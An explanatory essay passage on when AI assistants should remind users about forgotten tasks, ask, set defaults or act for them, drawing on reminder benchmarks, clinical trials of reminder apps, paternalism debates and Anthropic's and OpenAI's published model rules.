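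The decision also depends on who sets the values. Jogger's users set the values for their own lateness and absences, but the software inferred the penalty for interrupting them. If a company sets that penalty at 1 instead of 5, the value of reminding Ruth about the blood test on her fridge door rises from −2.66 to 1.34, though nothing about her memory or her morning has changed. She then gets a message about something she almost certainly remembers. A company that measures its success by how often people use the assistant has an incentive to choose the lower number, and nobody outside the company could tell from a single reminder that it had done so.

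It is probably fairest for the company to estimate the chance of a lapse, since it can check its estimates against what happens, and for the user to decide how much lapses and interruptions matter. Hardly anyone wants to put a price on their own forgetfulness, and Jogger needed seven prices from each user, but a rougher question might do. If Ruth would put up with ten messages to prevent one unwanted renewal, the assistant should remind her whenever it puts the chance of a lapse above one in ten. If she would put up with only two, it should wait until the chance is above one in two. She could give separate answers for money, health and everything else, and change them when the messages become a nuisance. She may not know how dangerous it is to miss a dose of the tablet, so her answer there should take account of her doctor's or pharmacist's advice.

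### How well assistants choose the moment

Jogger only had to search a calendar, but a modern assistant may have to find one relevant fact in a year of someone's life and then recognise when it matters. *MemoProAgent* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, October 2026), a paper by a team mostly at Meta, tested both abilities. Its benchmark, MemoProBench, pairs first-person video clips with an invented year of memories for the person wearing the camera. The memories average about 618,000 tokens (word fragments), and only about 0.19% of that text is relevant to the reminder. In one example, the memories record that the wearer tried caffeine pills a week ago and felt wired for hours. The right reminder is to skip them this time and choose tea or a small coffee.

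Each of the main test clips has a window, checked by human reviewers, when a reminder would be timely. An assistant passes only if it speaks exactly once, inside that window, and a language model judge accepts what it says. Repeating a correct reminder counts as a failure because the second one is considered a needless interruption.

To find out which part was difficult, Zeng and colleagues ran the test four ways on 150 clips. They either gave the assistant the relevant memories or made it rely on a standard search. They also either supplied that material only during the right window or supplied it throughout and let the assistant choose when to give the reminder. The table gives the percentage of clips that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Chat passed.

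| | Right moment supplied | Assistant chooses the moment |
|---|---|---|
| Right memories supplied | 96% | 38% |
| Memories found by search | 15.3% | 8% |

The 96% shows that the model can word a good reminder, but not that it can judge when to give one, because the memories appeared only when it was time to speak. With the right memories in view throughout, it usually spoke at the wrong time or too often. Finding the memories was harder still, since the score fell to 15.3% even when the model was given the timing. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, showed the same pattern at lower scores, from 77.3% with both kinds of help to 5.3% with neither.

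Giving a model more to read didn't help it hold back. With as much of the wearer's history as would fit, GPT-5.3-Chat gave a correct and timely reminder at some point in 83.9% of clips, which would look excellent if the only test were whether the user eventually heard something useful. But it spoke more than once in 99.9% of clips and passed none of them.

MemoProAgent, the team's own system, stores memories as a network linked to objects, so that seeing a mug brings up past events involving mugs. A separate step, the *gate*, then discards memories that are relevant but don't justify an interruption, such as a problem that the wearer has since solved. This raised Qwen's score from 7.0% to 37.5% on the main test. Zeng and colleagues then trained the model with a reward for one good, well-timed reminder and for silence at other times, which raised the score to 42.4%, the highest of any system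 on that test. The gain came from fewer repeated messages, which appeared in 13.5% of clips, down from 22.3%, while the share of clips with at least one correct reminder barely changed, from 54.6% to 54.0%.

Zeng and colleagues also removed the relevant memories from 150 clips, so the assistant should have stayed silent. Qwen with a standard search still spoke in 77.3% of them, and the trained MemoProAgent spoke in 14.0%. That is a large improvement, but if Ruth's day contained a hundred such stretches, she would still get at least 14 needless messages. Another experiment bears on annoyance, which Jogger's formula leaves out. When the researchers hid the assistant's earlier messages from it, its score fell from 37.3% to 8.0%, mostly because it began repeating itself.

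These scores measure how often assistants speak appropriately, but not whether they sensibly weigh the benefit of a reminder against the interruption. The test and the training reward both count every failure equally, so missing a safety hazard loses as many points as making an extra remark about sparkling water. Under Jogger's rule, missing the hazard would be far worse. The wearers' histories are also synthetic, and each main clip has only one reminder due. OpenAI and Anthropic had already released stronger models than the ones Zeng and colleagues tested, and newer models may well score higher. The risk of needless messages will remain, though, because Ruth needs nothing the vast majority of the time.

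Talukder and Haque (2026) give figures for this imbalance in *When to Assist and What to Suggest*. They tested systems that show a wearer a hint of a few words, such as a name, during a pause in conversation. About 12% of the 28,058 pauses in their test dialogues called for a hint. One of their better models for deciding when to give a hint wrongly chose only 3.5% of the 24,702 pauses that needed none, but that would still produce about 870 unneeded hints, against 3,356 pauses where a hint was due. When they scored timing and content together, only 24% of the hints exactly matched the expected answer at a moment that needed one. This is a lower limit on usefulness, since a near-synonym counted as wrong.

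Talukder and Haque argue that false alarms and misses affect the wearer differently, because a false alarm interrupts someone while a miss "leaves the wearer as they would be without the system". That is true for a new user, but once Ruth relies on the reminder and has stopped checking the pill box, a miss leaves her worse off than she would be without the system. An assistant should therefore be readier to remind a user about a task as the user comes to depend on its reminders. Talukder and Haque let whoever deploys the system set the acceptable rate of false alarms, which gives that party the same power over Ruth's attention as setting Jogger's cost of interruption.

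An assistant can also give a needless reminder because it fails to notice that the user has already dealt with something. *ProMemAgent* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 250 everyday scenarios, such as running out of oat milk and later passing a grocery shop. Each scenario has four versions, and a reminder would help in only one. In the others, the user has no chance to act, has already solved the problem, or never had it. The paper's own system, which links each need to later events that might have settled it, scored 9.7 points higher than the best alternative on a measure that penalises both needless and missed reminders. Such a link would stop an assistant from reminding Ruth on Thursday about a trial she cancelled on Wednesday.

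### Whether reminders change what people do

All these rules and tests assume that a well-timed reminder helps. The evidence for that is strongest for people with brain injuries. NeuroPage is a British service in which office staff enter a person's reminders and a pager delivers them on schedule. In *Reducing everyday memory and planning problems by means of a paging system*, Wilson, Emslie and colleagues (2001) tested it with 143 people aged 8 to 83 who had trouble with memory, planning, attention or organisation, most of them after a head injury or a stroke. In this *crossover* trial, the researchers randomly assigned people either to get a pager after two weeks of observation or to wait another seven weeks. They could then compare people with and without pagers over the same period, and each person's weeks with and without one.

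Across this trial and an earlier one, people's success at the tasks they had individually chosen rose by 30% on average. A later position paper, *Technologies to Support Community-Dwelling Persons With Dementia*, describes the drop in memory and planning failures as significant but notes that only a few of the participants had dementia. The trial supports giving people the reminders they have asked for, but it provides little evidence about models that predict lapses, because the tasks and times were set in advance and the pager didn't have to determine whether to send a reminder.

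*Using smartphone technology to improve prospective memory functioning* (2022) describes a four-week trial by Michael Scullin of Baylor University and colleagues. The 52 participants, whose average age was about 75, had mild dementia or mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking that leaves most daily activities intact. One group used a reminder app, and the other recorded their intentions with a voice-recorder app. Memory for daily intentions improved significantly on questionnaires and structured interviews, according to Physician's Weekly. But since both groups had an aid, the trial can't separate the effect of the phone from the effects of training, the researchers' attention or expecting to improve.

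A follow-up trial aims to fill part of this gap. TechANS Lab's *Smartphone-Based Solutions for Prospective Memory in Mild Cognitive Impairment and Dementia* describes a plan to assign 200 people to a reminder app or a paper-based memory system and check on them after three and six months. The researchers expect the app to do better, partly because it sends reminders automatically and lets relatives add them, but they say nobody yet knows which will work better over six months. The comparison is useful for assistants because Ruth's realistic alternative to an assistant is a calendar on the kitchen wall.

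*Effects of the Digital App "Support, Monitoring and Reminder Technology for Mild Dementia"* (Ghani, Thant and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest and least encouraging of these trials. The trial followed 1,078 people with mild cognitive impairment in Spain and Sweden for 18 months. About half received a tablet with the SMART4MD app, which reminded them about medicines and appointments and also offered games and photographs. The other half had their usual care.

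The main outcome was quality of life, scored out of 52 on a 13-question scale. After 18 months the app group scored 0.75 points higher (p = 0.03). This difference is small and may not be real. The trial's published plan specified a different statistical test, which gave a difference of 0.32 points that could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.45). Participants also knew which group they were in, which can affect how people rate their own lives.

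The medication results matter more for judging whether reminders work. Adherence, measured by nurses' counts of leftover pills, meant taking between 80% and 110% of the prescribed amount of each of two drugs. At 18 months, an estimated 47% of people with the app were adherent, compared with 38% of those without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 2 percentage points worse with the app to 20 points better, so the result is compatible with both a worthwhile benefit and no benefit. At 12 months, the app group had slightly lower adherence. The 18-month comparison included only 296 people, because many had left the trial and the researchers excluded anyone whose prescription had changed.

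Well under half of the comparison group was adherent at 18 months, so there was plenty of room for improvement. But forgetting may not have been the main obstacle. A pill count doesn't show whether someone forgot a tablet or skipped it because they disliked the side effects, and a reminder helps only those who forgot. In Jogger's terms, some of these people may have had a low chance of taking the tablet even if they remembered it.

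The trial also contains some indirect evidence about annoyance. About 40% of participants dropped out, but the rate was similar in both groups, so the app doesn't seem to have driven people away from the study. But participants could stay in the study and ignore the app. Half of the users whose activity the researchers analysed opened it 125 times or fewer in the first year, or about once every three days, though it was meant for daily use. In *AppReminders* (Jamieson, McClelland and colleagues, 2023), a smaller trial of reminder apps after brain injury, only 21 of the 29 people assigned to an app attended a session to learn about it. Some of the other eight may have been too ill or too busy, so this doesn't measure annoyance either, but a reminder system can't help people who never start using it.

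Reminders may also spare people some effort even when they would have done the task anyway. In a laboratory study of ten people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia, participants completed more tasks and did significantly less checking when they used a phone app (Hackett, Lehman and colleagues, 2020, *SmartPrompt Reminder Application Improves Everyday Task Completion and Reduces Inefficient Behaviors*). Checking takes time and attention, so a good reminder can sometimes reduce the number of interruptions in a day. Jogger's formula would miss this benefit because it assigns no value to a reminder when the person remembers. A laboratory study of ten people can't show how large the benefit would be at home.

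A company that runs an assistant for millions of people could measure the downsides of reminders much better than these trials did. With users' consent, it could randomly vary how many low-stakes reminders they receive, then count how many people turn off that kind of reminder, turn off all reminders, or stop responding to the ones that matter. The last is the most worrying sign. If Ruth starts swiping away the tablet reminder as quickly as the streaming ones, the assistant is sending too much, even if every message was worth sending by Jogger's rule. Counting only the tasks people complete after a reminder would hide this problem, because it leaves out the people who have stopped responding.

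Newer trials are testing devices that combine reminders with other kinds of help. In autumn 2026, UC Davis Health's *Clinical trial tests AI-assisted medication device for older adults with memory loss* announced research into whether an AI-assisted home device can help people with cognitive impairment keep to their medication. UC Davis' *Treatment Adherence clinical trials* lists two studies of such devices. One is recruiting people over 65 with dementia to test a dispenser called HiDO-ALZ. The device's maker is sponsoring the study, which plans to enrol 50 people, according to Clinical Trials Finder's *Preventing Medication Mismanagement in People Living With Dementia*. The other study, which has not started, will randomly assign 120 people with dementia to either a device called HomeCare or ordinary pill bottles and blister packs, and compare how well they take their medicines over 12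 months.

Good results from either study wouldn't show that reminders had worked. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's entry for an earlier trial of HiDO-ALZ, *Preventing Medication Mismanagement in People Living with Dementia Through Automated Medication Dispensing*, explains that the device alerts the patient, dispenses the pills, films each dose with facial recognition and makes the recordings available to carers. HomeCare also dispenses pills and alerts carers. Patients might do better because of the alert, because the right pills are already in the tray, or because a daughter rings when a dose is missed. To test whether the alert is enough by itself, researchers would need a third group that received only the alert. That group's results would matter most for someone like Ruth, who has an ordinary memory and might not want a camera filming her as she takes her tablets.

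## Reminding, asking, setting a default or acting for the user

Suppose the assistant has concluded that it should do something about Ruth's free trial. It could mention the renewal and leave the rest to her, or it could cancel the subscription and tell her afterwards. Engineers call these options *levels of automation* and rank them by how much the person still decides. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale in 1978, for undersea robots with human operators. It has ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human, but six are enough for Ruth's trial.

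| Level | What the assistant does | If Ruth does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Remind | Tells her that the trial renews on Friday | It renews |
| Ask | Asks whether she wants to keep the service | It renews |
| Prepare | Fills in the cancellation and waits for her approval | It renews |
| Set a default | Tells her it will cancel on Thursday unless she objects | It ends |
| Act and report | Cancels, then tells her | It ends |
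| Act silently | Cancels and leaves a line in a log | It ends |

The last column changes only once, between preparing the cancellation and setting a default. From the default on, the assistant takes Ruth's silence as permission. This is more serious for lapses than for most decisions, because someone likely to forget a renewal is also likely to miss the message giving her a chance to object. Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, describes the same problem with workplace pensions, where some employees stay in the default plan because they never look at the form that would let them leave. An outsider couldn't tell those employees from the ones who wanted the plan.

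### Choice engines and their critics

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard and co-author of *Nudge*, makes the best-known case for doing more than reminding. People often make choices that harm their future selves, and he calls these harms *internalities*. When Ruth signed up for the trial, she enjoyed a free month and left her future self to deal with the fee. In *Brave New World?* (2025), Sunstein proposes *choice engines*, AI systems that would help people overcome missing information and biases when making choices. He argued in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024) that these systems could save people money or time, or improve their health or safety.

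A choice engine would mostly work by *nudging*, which means steering people by changing how a choice is presented while leaving every option open. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a critical reply by Brendan McCord, gives the example of a system that has detected that its user eats sensibly all day but gives in to temptation at ten at night. At ten, it rearranges the menu without removing anything, and at other times it leaves the user alone.

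Sunstein's *Liberal AI* (2026) starts from the liberal defense of freedom of choice, which Mill and Hayek made partly by arguing that people know their own circumstances better than any official could. An AI system with access to someone's bank statements and medical records may have better information about some of those circumstances than the person can recall. Sunstein argues that such a system can respect autonomy and dignity while making people better off if it corrects particular mistakes and still lets the person refuse.

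The argument is especially persuasive for lapses. If Ruth has forgotten the trial, letting it renew doesn't respect any choice of hers. The renewal is itself a default, which the streaming company designed to make money, and an assistant that does nothing leaves it in place.

Sunstein also warns that choice engines might show human biases, or new ones that nobody has anticipated. Companies might use them to exploit customers' ignorance, and Sunstein wants legal safeguards against that. The benefits are also uncertain. Koralus mentions a 2022 analysis that found no evidence that nudging works in general after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The evidence for defaults is probably stronger than for most nudges, but the idea that AI could steer people to better choices is still a prediction.

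Koralus worries that without AI systems to help them choose, people may lose *agency*, the ability to act effectively, because modern life presents more decisions than anyone can handle and their competitors will be using the help. But people who use these systems may lose *autonomy*, which is governing oneself by one's own priorities, because the priorities that shape their lives come less and less from themselves. He calls the result "autocomplete for life," a phrase he borrows from McCord. With thirty accounts and nobody to help, Ruth misses deadlines she cares about. If an assistant settled all thirty for her, she might agree with each decision, but after a few years she might not be able to say why she pays for what she pays for.

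Sunstein has replied to this kind of criticism that nudges are inevitable, because every choice has to be presented in some way. Koralus disagrees. He argues that researchers have had to work hard to find wordings that reliably change what people choose, and that experience weakens some of the effects, so many choices have several fair presentations that lead to about the same result. He also distinguishes arrangements that arose by accident from those designed to change behaviour. But he accepts that some defaults have to stay, because deciding everything explicitly would exhaust people's attention. An assistant that handles lapses deals mostly with the minor decisions that would use up that attention, so his argument limits how many defaults it should set without ruling them out.

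He would rather have AI ask good questions, as Socrates did, than steer people towards answers. An assistant could usefully ask whether a streaming service is still worth the fee, but a user would find it tiresome to be asked at nine every evening whether a blood thinner is still worth taking.

McCord objects that the freedom to refuse doesn't protect autonomy. He relies on Mill's comparison of judgement to a muscle that improves only with use. Someone who accepts a choice engine's advice on a car may get a better car, but she hasn't weighed the options or worked out what she cares about. After ten years of this she can still refuse the advice, but she has little judgement left for deciding when to. Better advice makes it more sensible to defer, so her judgement weakens faster. McCord adds that the engine steers people towards what they would choose if they were informed and unbiased, and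 that the engine itself defines "unbiased".

The argument about practice is strong for decisions that take judgement, such as which car to buy, but much weaker for Ruth's tablet. She used her judgement when she agreed to the prescription. Noticing that it is nine o'clock may exercise her memory, but it doesn't teach her anything about what is worth wanting. The argument about definitions does apply to lapses, because anyone who corrects Ruth's lapses has to make assumptions about what she wants, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed.

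### Whether a reminder is paternalistic

*Paternalism* means overriding or steering a person's choice for that person's own good. *Paternalism after behavioral economics* (Sunstein, 2026) describes three camps. Coercive paternalists think the evidence of human error supports mandates and bans, libertarian paternalists think it supports nudges, and antipaternalists resist both conclusions. Sunstein lists reminders among the libertarian paternalists' tools, along with warnings, labels and automatic enrolment. If reminders are paternalistic, the assistant must justify each mention of the tablet.

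An ordinary reminder doesn't seem to fit the definition, though. Ruth decided to take the tablet every evening. At nine she has forgotten, so the message "time for your tablet" doesn't override any choice she is making. It reminds her of her own decision, and she can still ignore it. A secretary who mentions the three o'clock meeting isn't being paternalistic either. Automatic enrolment is different because it sets an outcome for people who may never have thought about pensions.

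A reminder becomes paternalistic when the user never intended to do the thing, as when an assistant tells a man who would rather read that he hasn't been to the gym this week. It is also paternalistic for the assistant to repeat a reminder after Ruth has said "I know", or to bring up money after she has asked it not to, because it expects her to be grateful later.

An assistant can also steer a user less obviously, by choosing which of her intentions to mention. Suppose Ruth means to do her physiotherapy exercises this afternoon and buy a cake on the way home. The assistant reminds her about the exercises but not the cake, and it does the same every week with wine, chocolate and late films. Each reminder serves an intention she formed herself, but the selection follows somebody else's idea of what is good for a woman of 71. She can't detect this from any one message, but the company could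 if it took intentions that users rated as equally important and compared how often the assistant mentioned the healthy ones and the indulgent ones.

A reminder that serves the user's own intention only has to be worth the interruption, but anything that steers or overrides the user needs further justification.

### When acting without asking is justified

London and Heidari (2023) offer such a justification in *Beneficent Intelligence*. They use the capability approach, which judges help by what it enables people to do and be. They distinguish a person's considered values from the preferences that happen to drive a particular choice, and they count help as meaningful if it advances the person's considered plans or secures basic abilities that everyone needs. On their account, interfering with a competent adult is wrong unless it meets strict conditions.

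Their example comes from Goldman, writing in 1980. Two friends are talking on a subway platform, and one of them wants the uptown train. Absorbed in the conversation, he says goodbye and steps onto the downtown train. The other friend grabs his hand and pulls him off. He is annoyed until he learns which train it was. London and Heidari think the friend acted rightly because four things were true:

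1. The friend knew what he would have chosen if he had been well informed and thinking clearly, given his own values.
2. He was unaware of a fact that would have led him to that choice.
3. The friend had no way to tell him in time for him to choose for himself.
4. The burden on him didn't outweigh the risk of his missing out.

Injuring the traveller to keep him off the train would have failed the last test, and so would stopping the whole train. London and Heidari expect justified cases to be fairly rare, but they count them as real assistance because the friend was serving the traveller's own goals.

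Most predicted lapses meet the requirement that the person is unaware of something, but few meet the requirement that nobody can tell her in time, because an assistant can usually reach its user in seconds. Ruth is at home on Thursday afternoon with her phone beside her, so the assistant would not be justified in cancelling the trial without asking. It would be justified if she had told it on Monday that she wanted to cancel and was now on a long flight without a connection, with the renewal due before she landed.

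Slips leave an assistant less time to step in. Ruth is about to send a message about her bank account to the wrong Anna. An assistant that held the message for ten seconds and asked "Anna Price from the choir?" would interfere only slightly and give her time to choose. It would then have no reason to go further, for example by deleting the message. Designers can generally look for the smallest interference that gives the user time to decide, which will often be a short delay.

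Another test is whether the action would surprise the user. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, in *The Intercepted Self*, discuss a definition by Gabriel and colleagues in which an AI assistant acts in line with its user's expectations and avoids strategies the user would think improbable. Schiller and colleagues suggest that users should recognise the assistant's actions as things they would or could have done themselves. This test needs a small change for lapses. Ruth wouldn't have cancelled the trial, because she had forgotten it, so the test should be whether she would recognise the cancellation as what she would have done if she had remembered. A company can get some evidence from how often users undo an action or ask why it happened, but this evidence is one-sided because people don't complain about actions they haven't noticed.

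The friend on the platform knew which train the traveller wanted, but an assistant can only estimate how likely it is to be right about what a user wants. London and Heidari don't specify how high that probability would have to be.

### Comparing acting with reminding

A simple calculation, using invented numbers, gives one way to set that threshold. Let w be the chance that Ruth still wants the trial cancelled, m the chance that a reminder fails, B the benefit of a cancellation she wants, and H the harm of one she doesn't.

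If the assistant cancels, the expected result is w × B − (1 − w) × H. If it reminds her, the expected result is w × (1 − m) × B, assuming that a reminder does no harm when she wants to keep the service. Acting is therefore better when:

w × m × B > (1 − w) × H

The left side is the expected benefit of acting instead of reminding, which arises only when Ruth wants to cancel and a reminder would have failed. The right side is the expected harm of acting when she has changed her mind. If m = 0.1, B = 100, H = 50 and w = 0.9, the left side is 9 and the right side is 5, so the assistant should act. If w is 0.8 instead, the sides are 8 and 10, so the assistant should remind her.

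The two options are equal when w = H / (H + m × B), which is 0.83 with these numbers. In the earlier example, four evenings of viewing reduced the chance that Ruth wanted to cancel to 0.36, far below this threshold. Small errors in w can also change the decision. If an assistant put w at 0.88 and was 6 percentage points too high, about the typical error of Schill's flashcard models, it would cancel when it should have sent a reminder.

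Under the formula, bad reminders also strengthen the case for acting for the user. At w = 0.8, raising m from 0.1 to 0.3 changes the comparison from 8 against 10 to 24 against 10, so the assistant should act. A company that sent vague messages at bad times could use their failure to justify taking decisions away from its users. It should improve its reminders first, and use the failure rate of a good reminder in the calculation.

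Setting a default can do better than either option. Suppose the assistant tells Ruth that it will cancel on Thursday unless she objects, and w is again 0.8. Compared with a plain reminder, the default gains 8 points by catching the cases where she wants to cancel and a reminder would have failed. It loses points when she wants to keep the service but doesn't say so. If she would fail to object only one time in ten, because she missed the message, the loss is 0.2 × 0.1 × 50, or 1 point. But people who want to keep a subscription are used to doing nothing, and may not read the whole sentence. If she would fail to object half the time, the loss is 5 points, and above 80% the default is worse than a reminder. The case for a default therefore depends on how often users who want to keep a service would fail to object. Few companies are likely to have measured this, but they could estimate it by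 asking users who stayed silent whether they had meant to agree.

The calculation leaves out at least two things. One is whether Ruth can undo the action. If she could rejoin at the same price in a minute, H might be 10 instead of 50, and at w = 0.8 the expected benefit of acting would be 8, against an expected harm of 2. If cancelling permanently loses her a discount, H stays high. Sending an email or deleting a photograph can be even harder to undo. Users can undo an action only if they find out about it in time, so an assistant that acts silently makes its mistakes more harmful. That is a good reason to avoid the last level in the table for anything the user would care about.

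The calculation also omits the value of deciding for oneself. Acting came out 4 points ahead at w = 0.9, so if making the decision is worth 5 points to Ruth, the assistant should leave it to her. She may not care who cancels a streaming trial, but she would probably care a great deal who chose the guests for her birthday, however well the assistant could predict the list. London and Heidari would object to scoring the options in points at all. They deliberately avoid putting every part of a person's life on one scale, partly because some philosophers hold that respect for people forbids trading away certain interests, whatever the gain. Ruth can have that kind of protection without settling the philosophical question if she can name the decisions she wants to keep for herself and the assistant leaves them out of the calculation.

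### Standing instructions

A *standing instruction* tells the assistant in advance what to do. For example, Ruth might record a request to cancel the trial unless she is still watching. This makes the case for acting much stronger, because she has authorised the action. It is difficult to say what the assistant should do if she gives the instruction on Monday and objects on Thursday.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, collect research that can support following either Ruth's Monday instruction or her Thursday objection. They describe preferences as layered, from passing wants through practical goals to lasting commitments and values. People often plan to be patient while both options are far off, then switch to the immediate reward as the moment approaches, so Ruth's instruction may express a commitment and her objection a passing want. But Kanwal and Tran also describe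 preferences changing with age and circumstances, and as people act on them. By Thursday, Ruth may have learned that she likes the service, so her earlier instruction isn't necessarily the wiser one.

For lapses, the answer is fairly easy. If the assistant announces that it is about to cancel, as she asked, and Ruth replies "Don't", she has noticed the renewal and made a decision. Her objection should win because there is no lapse left to correct, and cancelling anyway would no longer be helping her remember.

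Temptation is harder, because people sometimes give instructions in order to bind themselves. Suppose Ruth says at breakfast, "Don't order me any wine after ten at night, whatever I tell you then." The rule would be useless to her if the assistant dropped it at her first objection. It seems reasonable for the assistant to refuse the order at half past ten, since it is only withholding its own help and she can still buy wine herself. Locking her bank card while she was telling it to stop would be much less reasonable. Ruth could also choose in advance a waiting period for ending the rule, perhaps until the next morning, so that the rule would hold that night but she could still drop it.

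An objection may also rest on a mistake. Suppose Ruth says, "Stop reminding me, I've taken it," but the sensor shows that tonight's compartment is still full. The assistant should tell her what the sensor shows and go no further, because she then has the fact she was missing, and the sensor may be wrong.

Instructions that involve other people need more care. Imagine that Ruth agreed in March to let the assistant message her daughter after two missed tablets, and tonight she says, "Don't tell her." Her objection should stop the message, since it is her medical information. But the daughter may have come to assume that no message means no problem. A better arrangement would let Ruth pause the messages at any time and would tell her daughter only that they had paused, and Ruth should know about that notice when she first agrees. (All of this assumes that she can still make such decisions for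 herself. Advance instructions may carry a different weight for someone who is losing that ability.)

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's published rules

AI companies have begun to publish how they want their models to handle these choices. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which covers Anthropic's general-purpose models, asks Claude to respect users' right to decide matters within their own lives and to consider their long-term wellbeing "without being paternalistic or dishonest". Its most useful example for lapses is about programming. If Claude is fixing one bug and notices others, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. In Ruth's case, that would favour telling her about the renewal over cancelling the trial. Askell and colleagues also insist that being unhelpful is never automatically safe, so Claude could not assume that saying nothing was the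 safe choice.

OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models taking more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new part of the Spec covers how memories and past conversations should inform that understanding. This gives OpenAI's models more scope to infer what Ruth wants, and so to act paternalistically.

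OpenAI addresses that risk in its Model Spec, warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). A model may suggest that a user will regret sending an angry email and help the user think about it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

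That rule conflicts with the act-or-remind calculation, at least on a strict reading. When w is 0.9, the calculation favours cancelling. Under the Spec, the model should ask Ruth, because a 90% prediction that she would choose to cancel is still a prediction. A standing instruction removes the conflict because Ruth has already decided. It is unclear what the model should do if Ruth said on Monday that she would cancel, gave no instruction, and hasn't answered a message since. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The angry email example seems open to that complaint, since hardly anyone would want a model to suppress the email in secret.

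OpenAI and Anthropic emphasise different things about reliance. One of the five central values in OpenAI's Spec is strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Anthropic's test is whether users would, on reflection, endorse their reliance, so someone who wants working code needn't be taught how to write it. Ruth might endorse relying on the assistant for renewals but not for Italian. Either approach can handle that difference if the model has that information.

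Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants its models to confirm every action. Anthropic asks for particular caution before destructive steps, when a pause is most likely to be worthwhile. Mowshowitz reports that, under OpenAI's Spec, a model should check when it expects that the user might not endorse a request on reflection. OpenAI has also moved its rule on controlling and communicating side effects from the "root" level, which users can't change, to the "user" level, which they can override. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he also reports a view that it makes no practical difference. The change suits standing instructions, such as Ruth telling the assistant to stop reporting every cancelled trial. It is riskier if she agrees to that on her first day, before she has seen any of the assistant's mistakes. Meta promises that Muse will check before it sends an email or makes a purchase. This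 rule is cruder, but Ruth can predict what Muse will do. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, and accept that this makes a model's behaviour harder to predict and evaluate.

These documents describe how the two companies intend their models to behave, and both companies admit that the models sometimes fall short. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Outsiders could test this gap fairly easily by giving an assistant an invented user's email account containing a forgotten renewal, varying whether the user had left an instruction, and counting how often the assistant cancelled the renewal without asking.

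## Preserving a skill or compensating for its loss

A year of reminders might make Ruth worse at remembering her tablet on an evening when none arrives. Jogger's formula leaves out this risk. Pollack, Brown and colleagues had already worried about it when they designed Autominder, an early reminder system for older people with failing memories. Their 2003 paper, *Autominder*, lists four aims for the system: to keep users aware of their plans, to satisfy users and their carers, to avoid disrupting users' days, and to avoid making users rely on it too much, which would reduce their independence.

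*A Plan-Based Personalized Cognitive Orthotic* (McCarthy and Pollack, 2002) describes a planner that aims to keep the user aware of her activities while preserving her independence. It starts with a schedule that announces every activity at the earliest possible time, then revises it piece by piece. One rule deletes a reminder if the user is very likely to remember the activity anyway. Another moves the reminder to just after the time when she usually does the activity, so that she has a chance to start by herself. The planner scores each new version of the day, keeps the best and tries again. Plans with fewer reminders generally score higher, but a plan that omits the reminder for a critical activity scores minus infinity, so the planner can never drop that reminder for the sake of independence.

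Autominder also adjusted its reminders to what the user had done. Suppose a reminder to use the toilet is due at 11:00, but sensors on the robot that carries Autominder show the user going into the bathroom at 10:40 and staying a few minutes. The system cancels the reminder and moves the next one to about 13:40. If her favourite programme runs from 13:30 to 14:00, Autominder may remind her at 13:25 instead and explain why.

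Rudary, Singh and Pollack (2004), in *Adaptive Cognitive Orthotics*, replaced the hand-written rules with software that learned from rewards. The software gained a point for each activity started or finished on time and lost 0.6 for each reminder. One simulated user always forgot two of her activities and forgot two others a quarter of the time. After about ten days of data, the software had learned to remind her early about the activities she always forgot and to wait until the last moment for the rest. For an activity she forgets a quarter of the time, an early reminder always loses 0.6 points, while waiting to see whether she needs one loses 0.15 on average. Rudary and colleagues call the late reminder a "safety net".

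None of this work tested whether prompting people less preserves their memory. Nursing academics judged the 2002 planner on simulated days and clearly preferred it to simpler methods in the more realistic of two cases. A 2001 field test at a retirement community checked that the robot worked and that older people liked it, which the volunteers did. In the 2004 simulation, the researchers set the simulated user's forgetfulness themselves. Reminders could annoy her but couldn't affect her memory, so the software could not detect whether they would make a real user's memory worse. All three papers use the number and timing of reminders as a stand-in for reliance, which is reasonable but unproven.

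### Aids as part of the mind

Relying on an aid may not be a loss at all. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made the best-known case for this in 1998 with an invented man called Otto. *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, by Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, retells his story. Otto has mild dementia and keeps the facts he needs in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address, while someone with an ordinary memory would recall it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because the entry does the job of a memory. Opponents of this *extended mind* hypothesis say that tools like the notebook influence thinking but that the thinking itself stays inside the head.

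The hypothesis covers only some aids. *What Role(s) Will GenAI Play in Human Memory?* (Wilson, Goodge and colleagues, 2026) lists four conditions from Clark and Chalmers: the aid is reliably available, the person can easily access the information, she trusts it, and she has endorsed it in the past. If Ruth kept her appointments in an assistant that met all four, she would still remember them in the sense that matters. Asking how well she would do without it would be like asking how well she would do without part of her brain.

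People already depend on software in this way. In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) describe a taxi driver who has learned a city through a navigation app. She navigates very well with the app but would have almost no idea where to go without it. She always has it when she drives passengers, so they get where they are going. Telakivi and colleagues add that such aids can also supply abilities a person lacks, such as recognising emotions in faces.

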